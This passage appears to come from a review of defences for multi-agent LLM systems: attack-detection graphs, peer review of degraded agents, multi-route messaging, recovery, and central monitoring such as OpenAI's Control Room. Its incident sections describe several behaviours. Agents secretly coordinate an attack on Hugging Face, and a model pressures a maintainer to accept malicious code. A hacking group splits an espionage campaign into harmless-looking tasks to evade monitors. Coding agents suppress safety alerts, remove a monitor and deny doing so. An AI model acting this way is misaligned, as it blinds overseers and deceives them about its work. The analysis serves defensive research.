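*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) better isolates the effect of changing the graph, because its defence removes channels without altering the agents' messages.

After each round of discussion, G-Safeguard turns what each agent has said, and each message between agents, into embeddings. A graph neural network, a small model that processes a graph's nodes and edges, combines each agent's embedding with information from its neighbours to estimate the probability that the agent is under attack. The researchers trained the network on recorded discussions in which they had labelled the attackers.

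Before the next round, the system removes the outgoing channels of every agent it has flagged. Those agents can still receive messages but can no longer influence other agents. The table gives attack success rates for a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents.

| Attack | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to commonsense questions | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
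| False answers to general knowledge questions | 19.6% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Misuse of tools | 3.1% | 36.5% | 3.0% |

Removing channels brought the attack success rate back to about where it stood before the agents talked. This stopped the attack from spreading but did little about the initial harm. The defence did not always stop the spread completely. When the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, tool misuse still rose from 50.0% to 60.8% with the defence, compared with 69.6% without it.

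These results support the claim that changing the graph during the run can work better than keeping it fixed, but they depend on a detector already trained on labelled examples of the same types of attack. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *BlindGuard* that real operators rarely have such examples, because attacks are uncommon and attackers disguise them.

BlindGuard therefore learns only from normal discussions. To produce examples of abnormal behaviour, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of some normal replies. They train a network to give normal replies similar representations that differ from those of the noisy replies. Each representation combines an agent's own reply, its neighbours' replies and the average reply of the whole system.

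In use, the anomaly score of agent i is:

sᵢ = −(1/N) × Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

N is the number of agents, z is an agent's representation, and sim measures how similar two representations are. The less an agent resembles the group, the higher its score, and the system prunes the channels of the highest-scoring agents.

When attackers in a star graph gave false answers to commonsense questions, BlindGuard cut the attack success rate from 50.3% to 22.0%, close to G-Safeguard's 19.3%. In a random graph, the rate was 42.0% without a defence, 30.0% with BlindGuard and 19.0% with G-Safeguard. When Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on false answers and tested it on poisoned memories in a chain, 19.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.0% for BlindGuard. Labelled examples seem to help mainly against the kinds of attack the designers expected.

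The main tests made detection easier because they always had exactly three attackers and BlindGuard always flagged three agents. When it instead flagged every agent that scored above a fixed threshold, the success rate of poisoned memories in the star graph rose from 9.3% to 15.7%, though it hardly changed in some other graphs.

Miao and colleagues also examined the detector's mistakes on a question about the chance that a student would have to hand in homework. The detector could miss malicious agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible objections, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. It could also flag honest agents that reasoned unusually. Since the score measures difference from the group, honest agents might also stand out once attackers had persuaded most of the others.

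False alarms did little harm in these experiments. On questions without an attack, the system answered 88.3% to 90.0% correctly with BlindGuard and 90.0% without it. But all the agents were answering the same question, so the group could easily spare a few. A false alarm would do more harm if it cut off a company's only payment agent.

Both defences still need a central observer to collect every agent's replies before deciding which agents to cut off. If the detector fails, the system has no other way to identify which channels to remove. Hidden instructions cannot take over a small neural network, but an attacker who took control of the program around it could disconnect any agent.

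### The false alarm that stopped an attack

In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, agents connected in a star had to say where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. The attacker was one of the outer agents, but BlindGuard mistakenly flagged the honest hub and removed its outgoing channels. The false answer had already reached the hub, but removing those channels stopped it from spreading further, because the outer agents had no channels to one another.

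Miao and colleagues point out that the same mistake would help less in a random graph, where a false answer can spread along several paths. It would also do harm in a star whose agents depend on one another. For the company that pays its suppliers, it would be like a crash of the hub, which prevents false payments only by stopping the work.

A low attack success rate therefore does not prove that the detector identified the attacker. Such studies also need to report which agents the system removed and how much useful work it could still do.

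### Working around an agent that has got worse

*MeshHeal* deals with gray failures rather than attacks, and it relies on each agent's neighbours to review its work instead of a central detector. Several poor results are usually needed to show that an agent has become worse, and the system has to protect the tasks that arrive in the meantime. *MeshHeal* therefore separates the review of each piece of work from the longer record that decides how much work an agent receives.

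Every piece of work goes through a review before anyone uses it:

1. A neighbour with the necessary abilities scores the work three times, from 0 to 1, and the system takes the median.
2. If the median is 0.40 or less, or the three scores differ widely, two neighbours form a committee. They score the work separately, read each other's explanations and score it again.
3. If the average of their final scores is 0.40 or less, the two reviewers write corrected versions. One reviewer combines these, and the result replaces the original work.

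The original score still counts towards the agent's record. The agent's software compares it with the recent scores of healthy neighbours on the same type of work, and calls the difference a shortfall. It averages the last eight shortfalls and then calculates how unusual that average is:

z = (x − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

Here x is the agent's average shortfall, while m and p are the median and the 25th percentile of its healthy neighbours' average shortfalls. If m is 0 and p is −0.10, an agent with an average shortfall of 0.15 has a z of 1.5. This exceeds the first limit of 1.2, so the agent becomes "watched" and a committee reviews everything it produces. If its average shortfall rises to 0.30, z rises to 3. Two consecutive z values of 2 or more lead to isolation.

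An isolated agent no longer receives ordinary work, but its software continues to relay messages without calling its language model. Other agents can therefore still use the paths that run through it without relying on its poor judgement. This design makes sense when the model is weak, but it would be dangerous if an attacker controlled the software.

An isolated agent cannot show that it has recovered if it receives no work. After every ten tasks, it therefore becomes eligible for a probe, in which a neighbour sends it real work and a committee reviews the result. If z falls below 2, the agent returns to the watched state, and a later value below 1.2 restores it to normal.

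The main experiment used six agents and three sets of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions. Halfway through, the researchers switched two of the agents from GPT-OSS-120B to the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B.

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per task after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony, which votes on several parallel plans | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
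| SAC | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS, which routes by reputation | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen, with a central manager | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

MeshHeal was the most accurate and used less than half as many tokens as Symphony. RAPS and AgentNet also changed their routes in response to past results but still lost a lot of accuracy, so rerouting was evidently not enough by itself. Removing MeshHeal's step for correcting poor work lowered its accuracy after the failures by 5.6 percentage points on one set of questions.

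AutoGen did badly because one of the two degraded agents was its manager, which every task had to pass through. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the agents degraded and recovered at different times. AutoGen solved 65.9% of the problems when only the ordinary agent had degraded, 13.5% when only the manager had, and 77.0% once both had recovered. This is unusually direct evidence that a mandatory manager can be a single point of failure for the quality of the work. It does not show how well a central manager would perform if the system could replace it.

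MeshHeal isolated the two degraded agents after an average of 8.0 and 12.4 tasks, and kept them isolated until they recovered. After recovering, they took about 46 and 45 tasks to return to normal, so healthy agents went without ordinary work for some time. From the first failure onward, MeshHeal's accuracy here was only slightly higher than Symphony's (81.2% compared with 80.6%), but it again used less than half as many tokens.

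The method also worked in much larger networks. With 576 agents, a third of them degraded, MeshHeal isolated every degraded agent even when the graph had fewer than 1% of the channels in a complete graph.

However, the degraded agents were easy to spot. Their work averaged 0.08 in a check of the reviews, compared with 0.89 for healthy agents. Comparing agents with their neighbours helped more when the replacement model was not as weak. In that case, a simple cut-off score wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, while *MeshHeal* reports that its own method isolated none of them.

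The experiments show that a system without a centre can work around incompetent agents, but they did not test malicious ones, because none of the faulty agents tried to deceive the others. A malicious reviewer could give honest neighbours low scores, and a malicious agent could do good work during probes until it regained its place.

### Sending a message by several routes

A message can be altered in transit even when both agents are honest. Agents in different organisations often communicate through outside gateways, which decrypt each message before passing it on. A compromised gateway can therefore change the text, even though the connections on either side are encrypted. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) protects against this by sending each message over several routes.

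The sending agent writes its message once, and ordinary software fixes the exact bytes. With five routes, three carry the full message and its hash, while two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes report the same hash, then takes the text from any full copy that matches that hash. A route that does not deliver in time counts as a missing vote and does not lower the threshold of three.

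All the protection comes from having a majority of honest routes. The hash does not authenticate the message, because an attacker who changes the text can also calculate a new hash. With five routes, the correct message gets through even if two captured routes alter it or stay silent, because the three honest ones are enough. This matches Dolev's requirement of 2f + 1 separate paths to tolerate f captured ones. But ordinary outages use up the same margin, so the receiver would reject the message if one route were captured and two were broken.

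The number of routes matters less than whether they can fail together. If one company runs all five, an attacker who captures it captures every route. Splitting them two, two and one among three companies protects against the capture of any one company, but an attacker who captured two would hold at least three of the five routes. Lun and colleagues warn that companies which look separate may resell the same infrastructure, which would leave fewer independent groups than there appear to be.

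In tests with five routes, the attack success rate was 0% when attackers controlled one or two routes and 100% when they controlled three or more. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the rule itself, so it mainly confirms that their software worked. The whole method depends on real routes failing independently, but the experiments did not test this because all the routes shared one underlying service.

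MIRROR needs no extra calls to a language model. In one test, it used the same number of tokens as the unprotected system, while a defence that used a language model to judge messages used 35 times as many. In another test, the judge blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. MIRROR uses more bandwidth and may delay messages, but the researchers did not measure the delay.

The software also retires any route whose output differs from the majority's and sends later messages through a new one. This helps only if the attacker does not control the new route too. For example, if the attacker has captured a company, replacing one of that company's gateways with another does not help.

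Changing routes can help the attacker. Suppose an attacker controls two of five routes and can slow down an honest one without reading its traffic. The honest route misses its deadline, and the software retires it. If the replacement belongs to the captured company, the attacker now controls three routes and can forge messages. Lun and colleagues suggest retiring a route only when it reports the same wrong hash as another route, since a matching false value is better evidence of an attack than a missed deadline. They did not test either rule against an attacker who adapts to it.

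Digital signatures give stronger protection where organisations can manage the keys. The receiver can detect tampering on a single route, so one honest route is enough to deliver a valid message. Neither signatures nor extra routes help if the sending agent is compromised.

### Containment and recovery

Containment means cutting off a bad agent or route to prevent further harm from that source. Recovery means repairing the harm already done. Most of the results above measure containment, and a system that contains an attack may still be far from recovering.

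One reason is that honest agents can continue an attack after the attacker has gone. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls agents infected when an attacker has convinced them and they now spread the same falsehood. The researchers let attackers act for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with infected agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate under the first defence was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for tool misuse.

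INFA-Guard replaces attackers with copies of an agent it considers honest, but it keeps infected agents and uses a language model to remove malicious content from their replies. With GPT-4o-mini, tool misuse attacks succeeded in 67.5% of cases without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. On mathematics problems, G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard did equally well.

Replacing a compromised agent with a copy of an honest one works when all the agents have the same job. INFA-Guard copies the honest agent's role and tools as well as its model, so replacing a payment agent with a copy of the currency agent would leave no agent to make payments. The replicas in DynaTrust avoid this problem by keeping the role of the agent they replace.

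Neither kind of replacement cleans up the rest of the system. Suppose a compromised invoice reader sends a false account number before the system isolates it. Another agent may already have saved that number in the supplier's record, and a third may have included it in a summary. The new invoice reader has a clean memory, but it could read the false number from the record and treat it as confirmed.

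The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues that recovery should cover everything derived from the bad information, including summaries, search indexes, saved plans, permissions and shared files. Deleting the original message does not show that its influence has ended. Even a thorough repair covers only the copies someone has found, so the survey recommends letting users and auditors reopen a repair that the system has marked as finished.

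*PropGuard* (2026) goes further towards recovery than most defences. It traces contamination back to the agent where it began, cleans that agent's memory or other affected state, and produces a new reply. The system then repeats the later steps using the clean reply. This can correct an answer that depended on a false message, but it cannot undo an email already sent or a bank transfer already made.

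Cleaning an agent's memory can also destroy information it needs to do its job, such as real account numbers stored alongside a false one. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested repairs on agents whose memories an attacker had poisoned. The repair removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but only 62.5% passed the check that harmless memories had survived.

A saved copy of the system may cover only part of it, so restoring the copy may not be as simple as it seems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that scans software, removes malicious code and records that the software is safe. If the system then restores the old files but keeps the agent's newer memory, the agent may release the malicious version as verified. Similarly, if a company restores its ledger to an earlier state after the bank has sent a payment, an agent may pay the same invoice twice.

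Some actions therefore need a new action to offset them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, describes a design by Chang and Geng that borrows this method from databases. The system carries out a compensating step instead of treating the original step as if it never happened. For a false payment, this might mean asking the bank to return the money and adding a correction to the ledger.

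Removing an agent's channels does not cancel its credentials. An attacker who has copied the payment agent's bank login can keep using it from outside the system, and a replica that inherits the login would share it with the attacker. The company therefore has to cancel the old login and issue a new one, which makes the component that issues logins another trusted anchor.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that recovery should be a core requirement once an attack reaches memory or shared data. They note that undoing an attack is much harder in a multi-agent system than in a single agent, and that researchers have studied recovery less systematically than many forms of attack. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works and singles out 27 for closer attention to recovery. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds, how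 much information the system loses, or how much time and computing power recovery takes.

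## Failures observed in use, and surveys of the research

In most of the experiments, including those on rerouting, researchers chose the fault and when it began. Records of ordinary runs and reports of real incidents show which faults arise on their own. This evidence is harder to interpret, because nobody can repeat an incident with a different kind of oversight and compare the results.

### Results that nobody cross-checked

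Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, searched 147 recorded agent runs for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They report that in 78 of the runs (53.1%), the orchestrator accepted one sub-agent's result without cross-checking it. These runs contained 110 instances of the problem, 97.3% of them rated high-impact errors.

The recordings, known as traces, came from TRAIL, a public collection. Its agents were working on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, and SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The traces do not come from any company's daily work, although Bappy and colleagues call them "production traces". *TRAIL* (2025) also constrained the software agent, for example by limiting the length of its output, to bring out more errors. The 53.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the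 problem occurs in ordinary use.

Human experts labelled the errors in TRAIL, and Bappy and colleagues sorted the 836 errors in their 147 runs. They kept an error if an attacker could cause it on purpose, if it occurred at the same point in several runs, and if it affected work beyond the place where it began. This left 452 errors in 108 runs, which they divided into four groups, one of which was unchecked results. No attacker took part in any of the runs, so the study counts errors that an attacker could cause rather than actual attacks.

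According to *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), the GAIA runs in TRAIL used a manager agent and a search agent, while the software repair runs used a single coding agent. The percentages that Bappy and colleagues give for another group of errors imply that they studied 116 GAIA runs and 31 software runs. If all 78 runs with unchecked results came from GAIA, 67% of the multi-agent runs had unchecked results. If some came from the software runs, the group must include errors other than trusting a sub-agent, since a lone agent has no sub-agent. The GAIA manager could have repeated a search or checked a source itself, but it had no second search agent to consult.

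The study's only example of an unchecked result also fits the description badly. The orchestrator planned four searches, carried out none of them and answered from what it claimed to know from the literature, with no report from any sub-agent. This is closer to the planning failures that Zhu and colleagues blamed on orchestrators than to misplaced trust in another agent.

All 147 runs in TRAIL had a perfect security score, and Bappy and colleagues conclude that existing automated tools cannot detect these weaknesses. But *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scores as part of TRAIL's annotations, not as the output of an automated detector. A perfect score is also reasonable for a run that nobody attacked.

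Bappy and colleagues then attacked a system of ten agents, three of which checked the others' work. In one type of attack, they inserted false plans and forged verdicts from two of the checkers. The orchestrator accepted these without verification in 79% to 83% of attempts, depending on the model. Across all four types of attack, the system recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks. Adding checkers evidently does little good if the orchestrator cannot tell whether a verdict came from them, a problem that signed messages would address.

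The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture rather than the model, because success rates varied more by type of attack than by model. However, they tested only one architecture. They would have to run the same attacks on several architectures to find out how much the choice matters.

### Whether a central monitor was watching

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, reviews three real incidents. How each incident bears on the dispute over central auditors depends mainly on whether a central monitor failed, was missing or had only a partial view.

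| Incident | Central monitoring |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face | Missing, because OpenAI had switched it off |
| Claude Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer during UK government tests | Not described in the review |
| The hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage | Present, but it failed when the group divided the harmful work among agents |

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. They coordinated through a message board they had set up in secret. Anderson notes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled its monitoring systems for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents had worked together for months without the staff knowing about the board. OpenAI told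 Fortune that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads".

This incident shows that a decision made in one place can leave a whole group of agents unmonitored, but it is not evidence that a central monitor fails while it is running.

With no monitor in place, the agents did not check one another. Some reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing it, and Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. This is discouraging for designs that rely on agents to police one another, although nobody had given these agents that job. Anderson also notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who joined may have been unusually easy to persuade.

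In the UK tests, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to get the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories. Without knowing what monitoring was in place, we can't treat this incident as evidence for or against central auditors. But an auditor that examined one run at a time would have seen only one side of the coordination.

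The GTG-1002 case comes closest to a failure of central monitoring. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that the group GTG-1002 had used Claude to split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring systems did not recognise these tasks as parts of an attack. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed against this tactic, and believes that all current monitoring methods monitor each agent separately.

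Giving each agent its own auditor would not have solved this problem, because none of them would have examined the pieces together. An auditor that covered the whole system might not have solved it either. Yang and colleagues point out that such a monitor may have to rely on coarser records than a local one, which may have a detailed history of its neighbours.

Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, because copies of one model can go wrong together. Anderson does not consider adding another language model to grade behaviour during training a full solution, because if bad behaviour still earns high rewards, the agents have an incentive to hide it better.

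OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed to the attack by making them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, a central design can affect agents' behavior even when no orchestrator is present. Outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote, and the review calls its claims about the Hugging Face attack somewhat speculative.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

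In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents working on its own software had weakened the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. Both were doing routine engineering work, according to *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) dates the cases to 3 and 6 October.

One agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had instructions not to post messages in the company's chat service. It eventually treated safety alerts as such messages and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

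The other agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, removed a monitor while copying code from another project, although a different agent had told it never to do so. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it.

The Sol case resembles a gray failure. The monitor was still working and its records were complete, but its warnings no longer reached the people who could act on them. More auditors would not have helped if their alerts had gone through the same channel.

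Both agents had subagents that might have acted as a check. The Sol agent's subagent warned against silencing the alerts but carried out the order once its parent agent insisted. The Astra agent passed its subagent a weaker version of the rule about monitoring, and both the agent and its subagent then interpreted the weaker wording as permission. A second agent is unlikely to be much of a check if it gets its orders and its knowledge of the rules from the agent it is supposed to restrain. It would need the original rule and a way to raise objections with someone other than that agent.

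Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately alerts its security team. The company had also found several other cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off, so the monitor still covered the original agent but not the new work. This gap in coverage grows with every new process an agent can start, much as adding agents undermines proofs that assume a fixed set of agents.

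OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The agents may not have understood why monitoring mattered, or they may have tended to evade it. The company plans to test these explanations by comparing similar tasks, rerunning the agents from the same point and examining the models' internal activity.

Whatever the explanation, the agents had enough access during their normal work to weaken the system monitoring them, so an attacker did not have to capture it. Preventing agents from changing the monitor's settings would protect a single auditor or a committee equally well.

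OpenAI instead described changes to its central checks. The company requires an automatic reviewer whenever its staff use its coding tool Codex, and this reviewer now has specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI had already expected it to stop agents from getting around security measures. The company also plans to require a documented safety argument for the monitoring of every type of job, and to shut down any job that does not meet this requirement.

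### A central power to stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the company's research jobs from one place and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 10 November, explains that monitoring models examine each job's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, they can raise an alert or stop the job directly. Once a job is stopped, its next request for model output is refused.

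If Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the jobs connected to it get no more output until it works again. It is like the hub in the supplier payments example, where messages wait for the auditor's approval. OpenAI has accepted a possible loss of availability to maintain coverage. The system already covers all research jobs that use the company's most advanced models, so one breakdown could interrupt all of them.

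Control Room is therefore a deliberate single point of failure for availability. If jobs could continue while it was down, disabling it would be an easy way to escape control. The design is still vulnerable to capture. Someone who gained the power to issue stop orders could halt the research, and someone who prevented the monitoring models from sending them could leave a dangerous job running while Control Room appeared healthy.

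The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring model decides to intervene. In the Sol and Astra cases, no automated system made that decision, so stopping the jobs faster would not have helped by itself. Thirty-five seconds is also long enough for an agent to send a payment.

In *Misalignment monitoring*, its instructions for outside customers, OpenAI acknowledges similar limits in a separate monitoring service, which can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Depending on how a customer's software connects to the models, the service can monitor and stop conversations, only send alerts about them, or not cover them at all. OpenAI adds that because the service runs in parallel with the agent, an action may be complete before the service identifies a concern, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. The company advises customers to require human approval for actions with serious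 consequences.

Broad monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which its more capable models can use tools, and to all use of Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models need to produce their output.

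OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later in November, lists central monitoring alongside isolated test environments, model alignment and safeguards that block harmful output. Even so, OpenAI had just seen agents disable their monitors, and it chose to strengthen central control instead of spreading it among the agents. This shows what OpenAI considers practical, but it is not evidence that central control works better.

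### Successes that leave no record

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that agents breaking out of their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic were discovered by manual audits and outside researchers, but "not once by automated detection". Anthropic found its cases in an audit of 141,006 test runs, which it began after OpenAI's first incident became public.

That record looks very poor for automated monitors partly because lists of incidents leave out most of their successes. If a monitor stops an agent before it breaks out, there is no breakout to discover and probably nothing to report.

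Reported incidents alone don't show what share of harmful actions a central auditor stops. If the agents at one company attempt 1,000 harmful actions in a year and the auditor stops 990, the company has ten incidents to report. A company whose agents attempt 20 and whose auditor stops ten also has ten incidents to report, although its auditor stopped only half of the attempts instead of 99%.

Public reports leave out incidents that nobody noticed, and may leave out some that companies chose not to publish. None of the reported incidents comes with a comparison, such as a similar group of agents overseen by a committee or by no one. The reports can therefore show that a type of failure happens outside controlled experiments, but not how common it is or which design would have prevented it.

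An audit of every run, like Anthropic's, at least establishes how many runs the failures came from. To estimate how often an auditor succeeds, a company would also have to count the attempts the auditor blocked and check how many were real violations. It could plant harmless violations and count how many the auditor catches, much as TRUST proposes.

### Where one organisation's controls end

OpenAI can build something like Control Room because it runs all the jobs that the system controls. Companies whose agents deal with other companies' agents cannot do this. The Australian government commissioned a report on this problem from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. In the report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach". They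 distinguish three levels of shared governance, which the last column of the table applies to auditing.

| Governance | Who sets the rules | What one organisation's auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | Every agent |
| Federated | Several organisations, by agreement | Its own agents, and whatever the agreement allows |
| Open | No central authority | Its own agents and the messages they exchange with others |

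Suppose a company starts receiving invoices from its suppliers' own agents. The company's auditor can check each account number against company records, but it cannot tell whether an attacker has taken over a supplier's agent. The supplier might be able to tell, but it may have no reason to report its security problems. A federated agreement could require suppliers to report them.

Reid and colleagues stress that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on the level. As agents move into more open settings, safety relies increasingly on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. They identify who could act on each risk and describe the gaps where nobody can, but make no policy recommendations.

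Within one company, designers can choose whether to use a central auditor, but on the open internet no organisation has the authority to appoint one for everybody, however reliable that auditor might be. This is a reason to distribute the checking that has little to do with single points of failure. The signed traces proposed by Laws and colleagues seem better suited to the open internet, although everyone would still have to trust the same directory of signing keys.

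The institute's earlier report, from 2025, covered only agents controlled by one organisation. In it, Reid and colleagues treat a central orchestrator with specialised agents as one of several standard arrangements, alongside groups that solve problems together without an orchestrator. The orchestrator is a bottleneck for knowledge as well as messages, because it is generally the only agent with access to the whole task.

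But that report does not present decentralisation as a general solution. Its six main types of failure include the shared weaknesses of similar models and agents reinforcing one another's errors instead of judging independently. A company that replaced its orchestrator with a group of agents might remove the bottleneck but get a false consensus.

The two reports also emphasise different dangers. In 2025, Reid and colleagues concentrated on unreliable agents because they thought that most risks to organisations came from a lack of ability, not deception. The 2026 report includes agents that evade monitoring through hidden messages, and oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. An auditor that is good at catching honest mistakes may be much less effective against agents that can hide what they do.

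The 2025 report's advice on testing applies to both kinds of danger. It recommends exposing a system to real consequences in stages and combining several types of evidence, such as simulations, records of actual use and deliberate attacks. It also warns that testing agents one at a time cannot establish that the whole group is safe.

### What researchers have tested

Current research is far from these open settings. A survey by Yang and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers 197 works, 44 of which mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of those 44, the membership stays the same throughout a run. In the other two, agents can start a limited number of new agents, all under a single administrator.

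Communication channels can change even when a system's membership is fixed. But fixed membership leaves out several problems that rotating or replacing auditors would create in practice, such as deciding whether to admit a newcomer, how much to trust it and how to withdraw its access later. Most evaluations begin after someone has settled these questions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an attacker tries to join the pool of potential auditors.

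Many of the evaluations also cannot show whether having several agents caused the failure. The survey found 21 works on attacks that could affect a single agent as well as a group, but only six of them compared the two. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a group, but it might have worked just as well on one agent. For attacks that make sense only in a group, such as collusion, researchers can instead change the relationship between the agents, for example by removing a channel. Of 36 works that studied such effects, 12 did this.

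Of the 44 works, 20 examined complete traces of what the agents did, but only one of those 20 reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which others. Without such a graph, a trace may show that one agent received a false message and another later made a bad payment, but not that the message led to the payment. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a suspected causal path by replaying the run with one step changed or removed.

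Of the 44 works, 16 tested a defence as well as an attack or failure, so the evidence on defences is narrower than the evidence on attacks and failures.

The survey warns against comparing attack success rates from different studies. Thirteen of the 44 works calculated such a rate, but they counted different events. Suppose an attacker sends ten messages in each of ten runs, and six messages get through, each in a different run. The attack success rate is 60% if the researchers count runs and 6% if they count messages. A defence with a reported rate of 6% may therefore be no better than one with a rate of 60%.

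Even when two rates both count whole runs, they can leave out an important difference. If one defence stops an attack at the first agent and another stops it only after it has spread to five, both results count as failed attacks, but the second system has five agents to clean up. Yang and colleagues want researchers to name the unit they count, define success precisely and report separately how well the system does its ordinary work.

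The survey found little direct evidence about failures of the control plane, the shared components that route messages and monitor or manage the agents. These include the central auditors and orchestrators that critics worry about. Studies of how attacks spread between agents, or how a few agents manipulate a group's decision, are much more common. The survey lists only one established study, CORBA, as direct evidence on attacks against shared resources and the control plane. CORBA examined blocking behaviour that spreads from agent to agent and makes the system unavailable, which is different from capturing a central auditor.

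More direct tests include the corrupt judge in the MAS-Shield experiments and the weakened manager in the MeshHeal experiments. Both did serious damage, but the tests were added to studies of other defences and covered only a few kinds of task. Yang and colleagues caution that a weakness shown in a benchmark may not be common in systems people use.
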